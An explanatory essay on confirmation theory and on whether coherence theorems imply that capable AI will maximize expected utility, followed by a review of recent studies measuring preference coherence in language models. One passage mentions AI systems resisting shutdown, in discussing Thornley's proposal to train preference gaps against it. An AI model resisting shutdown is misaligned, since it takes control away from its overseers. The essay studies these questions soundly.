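Pierre Duhem pointed out that a hypothesis yields predictions only with the help of other assumptions. This matters when predictions succeed as well as when they fail. Hempel noted, for example, that physicists need mechanics and optics as well as general relativity to predict how the Sun's gravity will shift a star's apparent position. If the prediction comes true, the evidence supports the combination of these theories. The combination entails each theory in it, but evidence that makes a claim more probable need not make everything the claim entails more probable. Okasha and Thébault therefore argue in *Is there a Bayesian justification of hypothetico-deductive inference?* that when a theory needs auxiliary assumptions to yield a prediction, a correct prediction may not make the theory more probable.

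A theory's untested implications may also depend on assumptions that its successful predictions did not need. An engineer can combine the equations for a loaded beam with the stiffness of steel at ordinary temperatures and correctly predict how far a bridge will sag under a line of lorries. To predict what will happen if a fuel tanker burns underneath, the engineer needs figures for hot steel, which is weaker and less stiff. Correct predictions for more lorries would further support the equations but not the figures for hot steel.

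An untested consequence can differ from the tested ones in the system it concerns, as well as in the assumptions it depends on. Giere, in *Testing Theoretical Hypotheses*, stresses that the breadth of a bridging premise, which he calls a theoretical hypothesis, is crucial in judging what the evidence shows. The narrowest kind concerns a single system. An example is the hypothesis that the Sun and its planets behave as Newtonian particles, which observations of the planets test. Applying Newtonian mechanics to other stars requires a broader premise, even though the mathematics is the same.

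A record of correct predictions can also leave out details that matter. In an example that Okasha and Thébault adapt, five guests leave a party, and a theory holds that each will take someone else's hat. If the guests take hats at random, the theory has a probability of about 0.37. An observer who learns that the first four have taken someone else's hat should raise this to about 0.83. But if the observer also learns that the first two guests swapped hats with each other, and so did the next two, then the fifth guest must have the right hat and the theory is false. The theory's predictions about the first four guests were all correct, yet the details of who took which hat refute it. Someone who knows only that a framework's predictions have succeeded may likewise be missing details that count against its untested implications.

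### Chains of bridging premises

Applying a framework to the case people care about often requires several bridging premises. Suppose a drug shrinks tumours in mice, and a company wants to know whether it will lengthen patients' lives. The company may assume that human tumours depend on the same protein, that patients can tolerate an effective dose, and that patients with smaller tumours live longer. If each premise has a probability of 0.7 and they are independent, the probability that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. At least one premise is therefore probably false, even though each is more likely true than not.

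The premises in such arguments are rarely independent, however. The correct rule, which Hawthorne and Fitelson use in their proofs, is

P(A and B | E) = P(A | E) × P(B | A and E).

The second factor is the probability of B if A is true, which can be very different from the probability of B alone. If mice are a good guide to this disease in general, the premises will tend to be true together. If the second premise has a probability of 0.9 given the first, and the third has a probability of 0.9 given the first two, the probability of the chain is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.57. The premises can also conflict. For example, if human tumours respond only to large doses, patients may not be able to tolerate the dose that works. When three premises each have a probability of 0.7, the probability of the whole chain can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7.

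A sceptic can make a claim seem less probable by dividing the argument for it into smaller steps. Ten independent premises at 0.9 each have a joint probability of only about 0.35, even if the sceptic would have given the ten together 0.8 when asked about them directly. The product of the premises also leaves out the ways the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. The drug might lengthen lives in some way that nobody has thought of. If the chance of that is 0.2 when at least one premise is false, the probability of the conclusion is 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.2, or about 0.47.

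The most useful thing to ask about any framework is therefore how probable it is now, rather than how much its latest success has raised it. If the answer is 90 per cent, anything it entails is at least 90 per cent probable too, as long as the bridging premises are included in that figure. If the answer is much lower, people need to ask whether the tests reached the part of the framework that yields the untested implication. They also need to know what the rivals that fit the same evidence imply about it, since

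P(U | E) = P(T | E) + P(not T | E) × P(U | not T, E).

If a theory that implies U has a probability of 0.3, then U is certain if every rival also implies it, and has a probability of 0.3 if every rival rules it out. In 1859 the relevant rivals to Newton's law were laws of gravity that differed from it only slightly, and only close to the Sun. Urbain Le Verrier would have predicted Neptune just as well with such a law, and it could have accounted for Mercury's orbit without Vulcan.

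## Do coherence theorems show that capable AI will maximize expected utility?

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about preferences that economists still rely on. Some AI researchers use it, along with several related results, to predict what machines far more capable than today's will be like. Nobody disputes the proof, but people disagree about the premises that connect it to these predictions: that AI systems have preferences of the kind the theorem covers, that training removes preferences of any other kind, and that an expected utility maximizer must be goal-directed.

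### The theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. L ≻ M means that the agent prefers lottery L to lottery M, and L ≽ M means that it either prefers L or is indifferent. A mixture written pL + (1 − p)N gives L with probability p and N otherwise. There are four axioms:

1. Completeness. For any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
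2. Transitivity. If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
3. Continuity. If L ≻ M ≻ N, there are probabilities p and q, neither 0 nor 1, such that pL + (1 − p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1 − q)N. The agent will risk the worst option for a good enough chance of the best one, but not for a poor enough chance.
4. Independence. If L ≻ M, then pL + (1 − p)N ≻ pM + (1 − p)N for any N and any p between 0 and 1. Mixing the same alternative into both sides doesn't change the preference.

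If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function u, which gives each outcome ω a number, such that

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where L(ω) is the probability of outcome ω in lottery L. The converse also holds, so an agent that violates any of the axioms has no such function.

The proof uses probabilities to measure utility. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. Suppose the best is a week in Rome, the worst is a week at home, and someone is indifferent between a guaranteed week in Wales and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of Rome and a 40 per cent chance of home. Wales then has a utility of 0.6. Completeness and Continuity ensure that such a probability exists for every outcome, and Independence lets us swap Wales for the equivalent gamble inside any larger lottery.

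People often violate Independence. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people would rather have £1 million for certain than a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of £5 million, an 89 per cent chance of £1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of £5 million to an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, then for someone who maximizes expected utility, the first choice requires 0.11 × u(£1m) to be more than 0.10 × u(£5m), and the second requires it to be less.

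### Paying to go round in a circle

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention losses. The link to losses comes from money-pump arguments, which claim that an agent who violates an axiom would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) examines versions in which the agent knows in advance what choices it will face.

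Suppose a collector prefers painting A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £1 for any swap to a painting she prefers. She starts with A and pays £1 to swap it for C, £1 to swap C for B, and £1 to swap B for A. She now has A again and £3 less, and a dealer can repeat the trades.

A collector who saw this coming might refuse the first swap. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, defend a pump that works even on someone who thinks ahead. Suppose the dealer first offers her A for £1. If she declines, he offers her B for free, and if she declines again, she can choose between A and C for free. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would take C at the last stage, because she prefers it to A. She would therefore take B at the stage before, because she prefers it to C. Declining the first offer would leave her with B, so she pays £1 for A,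 which she prefers. Yet she could have had A for free by declining the first two offers and then choosing A.

Such pumps work against cycles, but preferences can violate Transitivity without forming a cycle, as Mongin (2012) notes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. For example, someone might be indifferent between coffee with no sugar and coffee with half a spoonful, and between half a spoonful and a whole one, yet prefer no sugar to a whole spoonful. To cover these cases, Gustafsson had to replace the options with lotteries and add another principle about choosing between them.

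### The argument about machines

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this reasoning to AI in 2007, and Yudkowsky developed it. In outline, the argument is:

1. An agent that is not an expected utility maximizer will follow dominated strategies in some situations.
2. Highly capable AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So highly capable AI systems will be expected utility maximizers.
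4. Expected utility maximizers are goal-directed.
5. So highly capable AI systems will be goal-directed.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) says that researchers who accepted this conclusion framed AI safety as the problem of making a maximizer safe. If advanced systems will inevitably be maximizers, planning for the safety of any other kind of system is a waste of time.

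People still make the argument, though often more cautiously. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, writes that an agent with intransitive preferences will pay to trade around a cycle and end up poorer, so competition may over time favour agents that behave as if they were maximizing something. Levine also argues, independently of money pumps, that reinforcement learning, the main method for training AI agents, has a built-in objective because it scores a system's actions with a numerical reward.

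### What the theorems leave out

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that none of the theorems AI safety researchers had cited supports the claim that agents that don't maximize expected utility follow dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links four axioms to a utility function, and Leonard Savage's theorem does the same for agents whose probabilities are not given in advance. Neither theorem is about losses. Dutch book arguments are about guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences.

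Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to showing that capable AI will maximize expected utility. A policy is a rule for acting on what one observes. Under the theorem, a policy maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the possible states of the world if no other policy does at least as well in every state and better in some. But the theorem assumes Completeness and Transitivity, so it applies only to agents that can already rank the results of every action in every state.

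Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that a theorem about losses is easy to prove. Suppose an agent has a price it would pay to move between any two states of the world, where a negative price means it would need compensation. Suppose also that it can't be money-pumped, meaning that nobody can profit by taking it on a round trip. Then if it would pay to move from state 1 to state 2, and from 2 to 3, it must demand compensation to move from 3 back to 1. Thornley accepted the proof but said it rules out only cycles. The theorem also assumes that the agent has a price for every move, which is a form of Completeness.

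Shah and Thornley eventually agreed that, mathematically, an agent with complete and transitive preferences either maximizes expected utility or is liable to follow dominated strategies. Shah thought leaving out "with complete and transitive preferences" was harmless, since any description of a theorem in English omits some assumptions. Thornley thought the omission was serious, and for predicting AI he was right, because whether a future system's preferences will be complete is a large part of what the argument was supposed to settle.

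### An agent with a gap in its preferences

*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists economists who have argued that rationality doesn't require Completeness, including Robert Aumann, Truman Bewley and Michael Mandler. They distinguish indifference from having no preference at all. The paper also mentions the defence that makes Completeness sound trivial, which is that an agent facing two options has to do something.

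Thornley's example shows how to tell indifference from a gap in preferences. Someone can have either a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither to the other. If they were indifferent, they would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have a gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

Let A be the egg with a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A. A dealer offers to swap A for B, and the agent may accept, because it doesn't prefer A to B. The dealer then offers to swap B for A-minus, and again the agent may accept. If it accepts both trades, it has lost a dollar for nothing, so it has followed a dominated strategy.

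Unlike the collector, this agent could have refused the last swap without violating any of its preferences. Thornley proposed a rule that an agent should never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, the agent refuses A-minus because it has given up A, and it keeps the album. An agent that knows what offers are coming, thinks ahead and has transitive strict preferences can always follow the rule. It would be unable to do so only if every outcome still available were worse than something it had turned down, and by thinking ahead it would avoid that situation.

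Gustafsson discusses this pump and defends Completeness using further principles about rational choice. One is that what is rational at a given point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. Suppose two agents each hold the album and can swap it for the egg alone. One gave up the egg and a dollar for the album a minute ago, and the other has owned the album all along. They have the same preferences and can reach the same outcomes, so the principle implies that the same choices are rational for both. Thornley's rule forbids the swap only for the first agent, so it violates the principle.

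Philosophers can reasonably disagree about whether rational agents should ignore options they have turned down. But the argument about AI is a prediction about what machines will do, and a machine with a memory can follow Thornley's rule even if it is irrational by Gustafsson's standard. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms have the same problem, because they use Completeness.

His argument for Continuity is also weaker. Bales (2023) explains in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that an agent that violates Continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of some terrible outcome, and also pay a penny to avoid a risk of 0.1 per cent or one in a billion. That looks strange, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because each penny buys a real reduction in risk.

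*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) shows that an agent can avoid dominated strategies without having complete preferences. Petersen generalized Thornley's rule by adapting a method from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015), which argues that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive, as long as they contain no cycle with at least one strict preference. Under Petersen's rule, the agent compares whole plans, discards any plan to which it prefers another, and breaks ties by ruling out plans that were worse than another at an earlier stage. Petersen proved that an agent following this rule never has to accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain, and extended the result to agents that are uncertain about what will happen.

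Incomplete preferences do cause a different problem. It seems obvious that anyone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that this principle conflicts with Independence if an agent's preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options. Such an agent must give up one or the other, though giving up either is not the same as being money-pumped.

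### Would the gap last?

Yudkowsky objected that a dealer could complete a money pump by moving such an agent between things it can't compare, because an agent with no preference wouldn't object. Thornley's rule prevents this. Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete example of something powerful that steers the future, avoids dominated strategies and doesn't look like a maximizer. Thornley told him to imagine an agent as powerful as he liked, with the preferences about A, A-minus and B described above. That example is enough to refute the claim that a powerful agent that avoids dominated strategies must look like a maximizer, but it isn't evidence that anyone can build such an agent or that training would produce one.

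Other critics argued that the rule closes the gap in practice. After giving up A for B, the agent will always refuse A-minus, just as it would if it preferred B to A-minus. As it makes more choices, it may come to behave like an agent with complete preferences. Petersen proved limits on this effect for agents that don't know what choices lie ahead. The gaps don't close at all if no new options appear, and they close only up to a fixed bound if new options appear. Wentworth objected that if an agent picks a whole plan at the start, it will act from then on as if its preferences were complete, so the gap closes immediately. Petersen answered that if the agent faces A, A-minus and B again, it may take A this time, which an agent that really preferred B would never do.

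Wentworth and Lorell (2023) make a different objection in *Why Not Subagents?*, that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to fill them. In their example, John and David share a pizza and swap it only if both prefer the new one. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either. If they have mushroom, John vetoes a swap to anchovy. If they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap to pepperoni. They would do better with a deal in which John sometimes gives up the first veto and David sometimes gives up the second. With the right probabilities, they get anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni more often and mushroom less. When both give up their vetoes, the pair has a complete ranking, with pepperoni first, then anchovy, then mushroom.

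Thornley replied that a pair that thought ahead would not need the deal. Knowing that an offer of pepperoni was coming, they would accept the anchovy on the way to it. A pair that didn't think ahead would never know what it had missed, so it would have no reason to change. A designer with more foresight might still want to close the gap, but Thornley showed that this doesn't always help. Suppose a short-sighted agent chooses A with probability p and B otherwise. Half the time, choosing A means missing a later chance at something better than A, and half the time choosing B means missing something better than B. The chance of missing out is

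0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is, so making the agent always choose A, or always B, gains nothing. Wentworth answered that real agents may think ahead without knowing which offers will come, and that small, fully known sets of choices are a poor model of the world. Thornley thought agents could handle this by treating an uncertain future offer as a lottery.

Thornley hopes that engineers can use gaps to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown, by training them to have no preference between being shut down earlier or later. Whether such gaps would last depends on what training rewards, and one reason to expect it to favour complete preferences has nothing to do with money pumps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that companies collecting human judgements for training generally make people say which of two answers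 is better and don't let them say that the two can't be compared. The paper treats this as a basic flaw in current methods. If this does make AI systems' preferences more complete, the cause is a way of collecting data that engineers could change.

### Any behaviour maximizes something

Even if highly capable AI systems turn out to maximize expected utility, it doesn't follow that they will be goal-directed. Shah argued in 2018 that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that lies on the floor and twitches maximizes expected utility under a function that assigns 1 to any history of the world in which the robot makes exactly the twitches it does make, and 0 to every other history. The robot's behaviour gives it a utility of 1, the highest possible.

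Bales uses the same device to defend an agent that seems to be caught in a money pump. The agent swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. Its preferences look cyclic, but perhaps it values a banana most at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. If so, each penny bought what it wanted at the time. Travellers do much the same when they pay to fly to Paris and then pay to fly home.

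This creates a dilemma for the argument about machines. If an agent's utility can depend on the whole history of the world, then no behaviour counts as a money pump, and we can't predict what an AI system will do from the fact that it is a maximizer. If utility can depend only on certain things, such as which painting the collector owns and how much money she has, then money pumps are real losses, but we have assumed from the start that the agent cares about those things and not about the order in which they come.

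Wentworth accepted that coherence theorems barely constrain behaviour if any history can count as an outcome, but he thought it misleading to stop there, because they do constrain it once we specify which resources and outcomes matter, which is often easy in practice. For instance, suppose a health service funds one treatment that costs £50,000 per life saved but refuses another that costs £5,000. Moving £50,000 from the first to the second would save ten lives instead of one, so the service is either wasting money or has goals other than saving lives. His prediction about bacteria relied on the same kind of reasoning.

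Shah agreed that the theorems have content in such cases. He had objected only to the abstract argument that infers a system is dangerous from its intelligence alone. Bales similarly concludes that predicting an AI system's behaviour requires evidence about its utility function. A system that gains one unit of utility for every chess game anyone wins, anywhere and at any time, might have reason to acquire a lot of resources, while a system that values only its own next twitch has no such reason. The axioms allow both utility functions, so evidence about which one a system has must come from elsewhere.

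### A push towards coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, thinks Shah's argument proves less than many people took it to. It shows that coherence doesn't strictly rule out any behaviour, but coherence could still make some behaviours much more likely. Whether an agent is coherent also depends on the preferences it really has, not just on whether an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behaviour.

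In Grace's example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. The program may just like that sequence of purchases. But if it contains some mechanisms that push it toward better memberships and others that push it toward saving money, and their relative strength changes from one decision to the next, then both the program, by its own standards, and its makers have a reason to change it.

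Grace compares this to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the view, while the other is stuck because they can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably drive off once they settle the argument.

She describes three ways such conflicts could disappear from AI systems: a system may reform itself, its designers may select more coherent versions, or coherent systems may outcompete others. She expects the resulting system to resemble the original but waste less. A system that treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to start valuing some exact sequence of trades. Because it no longer works against itself, it will push the world more consistently in one direction, and in that sense it will be more goal-directed.

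This claim is much weaker than the original argument, as Grace says. She doesn't know how strong the push toward coherence is. It hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years; people still make the choices Allais described. And a system with nothing resembling preferences may not be subject to it at all. So her argument gives some reason to expect goal-directed AI, but doesn't show that it is likely.

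### Whether avoiding exploitation is worth the cost

Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, asks how much an AI system would gain from being immune to money pumps. A system that could be exploited but never is loses nothing. To exploit the collector, a dealer has to know her preferences, own the right paintings and want to cheat her. Most real exploitation also relies on other methods, such as fraud, trading on better information and military threats, and an AI system with perfectly coherent preferences would still be vulnerable to all of these.

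Immunity also has drawbacks. Engineers could use the time they spend making a system coherent to teach it to spot fraud instead. Exact maximization can also take an enormous amount of computing. If the value of a plan depends on how 60 yes-or-no decisions combine, there are 2⁶⁰ plans, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 36 years to check them all. Some utility functions are much easier, such as those in which each decision adds a separate value. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that for a large class of others, no agent can make choices that satisfy the axioms in a feasible amount of time. Levine, too, calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious weakness of the classical picture.

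An AI system might even have a reason to avoid making its successor coherent. Suppose its preferences form the same cycle as the collector's, and it designs a coherent successor that ranks A above B and B above C. The successor will pay to swap C for A, even though the original system prefers C to A.

Successful organizations tolerate incoherence too. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol make up a company's board. From best to worst, Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, presumably because nobody manages to exploit such cycles or because voting has other advantages.

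Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity probably outweigh the benefits. He expects pressure towards rough coherence, strongest in situations a system often meets and in those where someone is likely to exploit it. Rough coherence still allows a good deal of goal-directed behaviour. But unlike Thornley, he also suspects that the money-pump argument for Completeness succeeds when the aim is to model an AI system's behaviour.

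### What the theory's successes can support

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Wald and Petersen's results about agents with gaps in their preferences are all proved, and they don't conflict because they start from different assumptions. To conclude that capable AI will maximize expected utility, we must also assume that an AI system has preferences about outcomes in the world, that these preferences have no lasting gaps, and that training removes nearly all wasteful behavior. No further theorem about ideal agents can establish these premises, but expected utility theory's long record in economics and engineering might seem to support them.

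Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the assumption that people maximize the satisfaction of their preferences "wildly successful" and the bedrock of modern economics. They also list ways in which people regularly depart from it, for instance by caring more about losses than about equal gains. Engineers who want AI systems to learn what people value therefore often use a looser model, in which the probability of a choice c is proportional to

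exp(β × expected utility of c).

In the model, people choose at random if β is 0, and they choose the best option more often as β grows. If one of two options is better by one unit of utility, people pick it 73 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 95 per cent of the time when β is 3. Since even a person who fits the model well sometimes picks the worse option, the model's success is evidence that people roughly maximize utility, not that they satisfy the axioms.

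The same is true of the Moon landings, Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for expected utility. Humans reached the Moon even though they violate Independence when choosing between Allais's lotteries. The landings are good evidence that rough coherence is enough to achieve extraordinary things, so they count against the idea that a highly capable agent must have removed every inconsistency from its preferences.

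Economists have mostly tested the theory on humans, and often on choices about money and goods that people obviously want. It is clear which outcomes matter in those cases, but Shah's argument shows that we can't take this for granted with an unfamiliar kind of mind. In engineering, the bridging premise is often true because engineers design the system to satisfy it. For example, programmers who write a chess program to search for the move with the highest score know that it maximizes the score. The program's success shows that maximizers can be very capable, but not that every capable system is a maximizer.

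Modern AI systems are harder to judge because engineers choose the reward but don't write the preferences that training produces. Levine warns that a system trained to maximize a reward often doesn't adopt that reward as its own goal, especially in conditions unlike those of its training. Researchers have to test the system itself to find out what it prefers and whether its preferences are complete and transitive, as *Utility Engineering* (2025) does with language models.

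## Do AI systems become more coherent as they become more capable?

The argument from coherence theorems implies that language models should become more coherent as they become more capable. Since early 2025, several teams have tested language models for what they call coherence. Some found that it rises with capability, some found no such trend, and one found that larger models sometimes have less of it. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams measured different things.

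### Fitting a utility function to choices

For *Utility Engineering*, researchers at the Center for AI Safety and two universities wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. Models sometimes change their answers, so the researchers asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order.

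They then assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average. If outcome x has average μ(x) and spread σ(x), the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ turns a distance into a probability using the bell curve. Suppose a parrot has an average utility of 1.0 and a coffee mug 0.2, each with a spread of 0.5. The distance is 0.8/0.71, or about 1.13, so the model should choose the parrot 87 per cent of the time. A computer adjusts the averages and spreads until the formula matches the observed choices, and the researchers then test it on pairs they left out.

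For GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random. Across the models, this accuracy rose with scores on MMLU, an exam of general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 none). Cycles like the painting collector's became rarer with scale and made up less than 1 per cent of triplets of outcomes in the largest models. For gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, the gap between the models' valuations and the expected utilities shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.87.

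*Utility Engineering* concludes that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". The fit is evidence that larger models rank outcomes more consistently when asked. It is weaker evidence that their preferences are complete, because even a model with a gap in its preferences had to pick one option. The paper treats more decisive answers as a sign of completeness, whereas Thornley tests for a gap by improving one option slightly and asking again.

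### Making one option better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a test much like this. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, for example by changing a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. They had another model, GPT-5.5, check the order of each seven-step "ladder" and discarded those whose order it could not recover. They then compared every step with the same 30 outside statements, 20 times each.

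If a model chooses a mediocre generator over some other outcome, it should also choose an excellent one. A ladder therefore passes against a given statement only if the model never chooses a better version less often than a worse one. On average, the 16 model configurations passed 59.5 per cent of the time. The researchers ran six models both with and without reasoning, in which a model works through the question in writing before it answers. The percentages that passed were:

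| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

GPT-5.4 is larger than GPT-5.4-Mini but did worse both with and without reasoning. Even with reasoning, it scored slightly below Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model that passed 60.0 per cent of the time without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't emerge from scale and that reasoning matters more. But the evidence about reasoning comes mostly from the GPT-5.4 family, and GLM-4.5 did worse with reasoning.

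The test is also very strict. A model with an independent one-in-twelve chance of slipping at each step would pass only (11/12)⁶, or 59 per cent, of the time. Even a drop from ten choices out of 20 to nine counts as a failure, and random variation could easily cause that. But the models did understand the ladders, picking the better of two steps on the same ladder 97.3 per cent of the time. They applied that order much less reliably when comparing the steps with something else.

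A model can also pass without responding to the improvements at all, because the test only requires that it never choose an option less often as that option improves. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but it chose the improving option reliably more often along the ladder in only 58.0 per cent of comparisons, the lowest figure of any configuration. This may be reasonable, since no improvement to a generator would make it outweigh a cure for cancer. A model with a gap in its preferences would instead choose each option about half the time, however much one of them improved. Ajayi and colleagues report that most rates were near 0 or 1. But they set the models to always give their most likely answer, so a model that leaned 51 to 49 towards one option would choose it every time.

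### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model can state a preference without having to act on it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore had 20 models from ten companies choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, from a set of 200 in the style of the website Quora. In another, they chose between professional tasks from nine sectors of the economy and started work. The researchers stopped them after about a page to save money, but hadn't told them in advance.

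For the questions, more capable models produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between the frequency of cycles and a general index of capability. This is the best evidence so far that coherence in acted choices rises with capability, but part of the correlation arises because some models strongly favour the first option and others the second, whatever the options are. On the professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 257 to 1. If a model always picked the first option and the order was random, its three choices in a triplet would form one of eight equally likely patterns. Two of these patterns are cycles, so a quarter of its triplets would be cycles even if it had no preferences about the tasks.

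When the researchers removed the models with a strong position bias, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60 among the remaining 14. The rank correlation was −0.43, which could easily be chance with so few models. For the professional tasks, the correlation was −0.25 among 13 models, too weak to distinguish from no relationship. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. They are right that a dealer could exploit a model that always takes the first offer. But if this bias explains much of the trend, more capable models may be better at reading both options rather than more consistent in their values.

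*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found a similar weakness in choices between investments. The twelve models it tested ranked investments consistently and rejected any with both a lower return and a higher risk. But moving an investment to a different place in the list could change how much a model valued it, and adding a clearly worse third investment could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. These shifts change a choice only when two options are nearly equal, so a test with clearly different options will mostly miss them.

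The preferences in Wang's experiments are about what a model does next. The models preferred answering abstract, reflective questions, and they tended to avoid longer versions of tedious tasks such as sorting words alphabetically. More capable models avoided tedium more. A system could fully satisfy these preferences without trying to change anything else in the world.

### Offering the preferred outcome as a prize

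Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven language models work harder for a prize they want than for one they don't, as people usually do. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices among policies and among ways of saving lives that differed in the religion, nationality or species of those saved. The fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting with an average accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889. By the standard of *Utility Engineering*, these models were very coherent.

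The researchers then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations. They described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Three AI judges compared the entries without knowing which outcome the sponsor had offered.

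Leaving out ties, entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). This is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement. The models had room to improve, because entries written after a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8 per cent of the time against entries written without one. Consequences also had some effect, as entries that would have funded something harmful won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no stated consequence.

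This result counts against treating the fitted utilities as goals, but it has other possible explanations. The models may not have believed the sponsor was real. Training may also have taught them to work equally well for any client and to hold back when a request looks harmful. *Utility Engineering* did find some connection between the fitted utilities and behaviour outside the paired choices. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, larger models named the option with the highest fitted utility more often than smaller ones did. But those answers are still statements of preference, whereas Zhou and Ackerman tested whether preferences affected anything else the model did.

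### Noise, or several rankings at once

Fitting one utility function to a model means treating its contradictory answers as noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested that assumption on seven models that anyone can download. The models compared 50 items in each of four sets, judging which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which American city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life.

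Suppose a model has a single ranking, with the same kind of random noise for every item. If it chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, it must choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule by more than noise could explain, and their choices remained inconsistent when the researchers held the wording and order of the options fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

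This doesn't fully refute the formula in *Utility Engineering*, which lets some outcomes have noisier utilities than others. A model with unequal noise can break the 80 per cent rule and still have a single ranking. But the formula can't produce a cycle like the one with the athlete unless the sample of answers happens to be misleading.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it had several consistent rankings and used one of them at random for each answer. The model's overall choices could then form a cycle even though each answer came from a consistent ranking, just as the majority votes of Alice, Bob and Carol's company board do. If the model used each board member's ranking a third of the time, it would choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each two thirds of the time.

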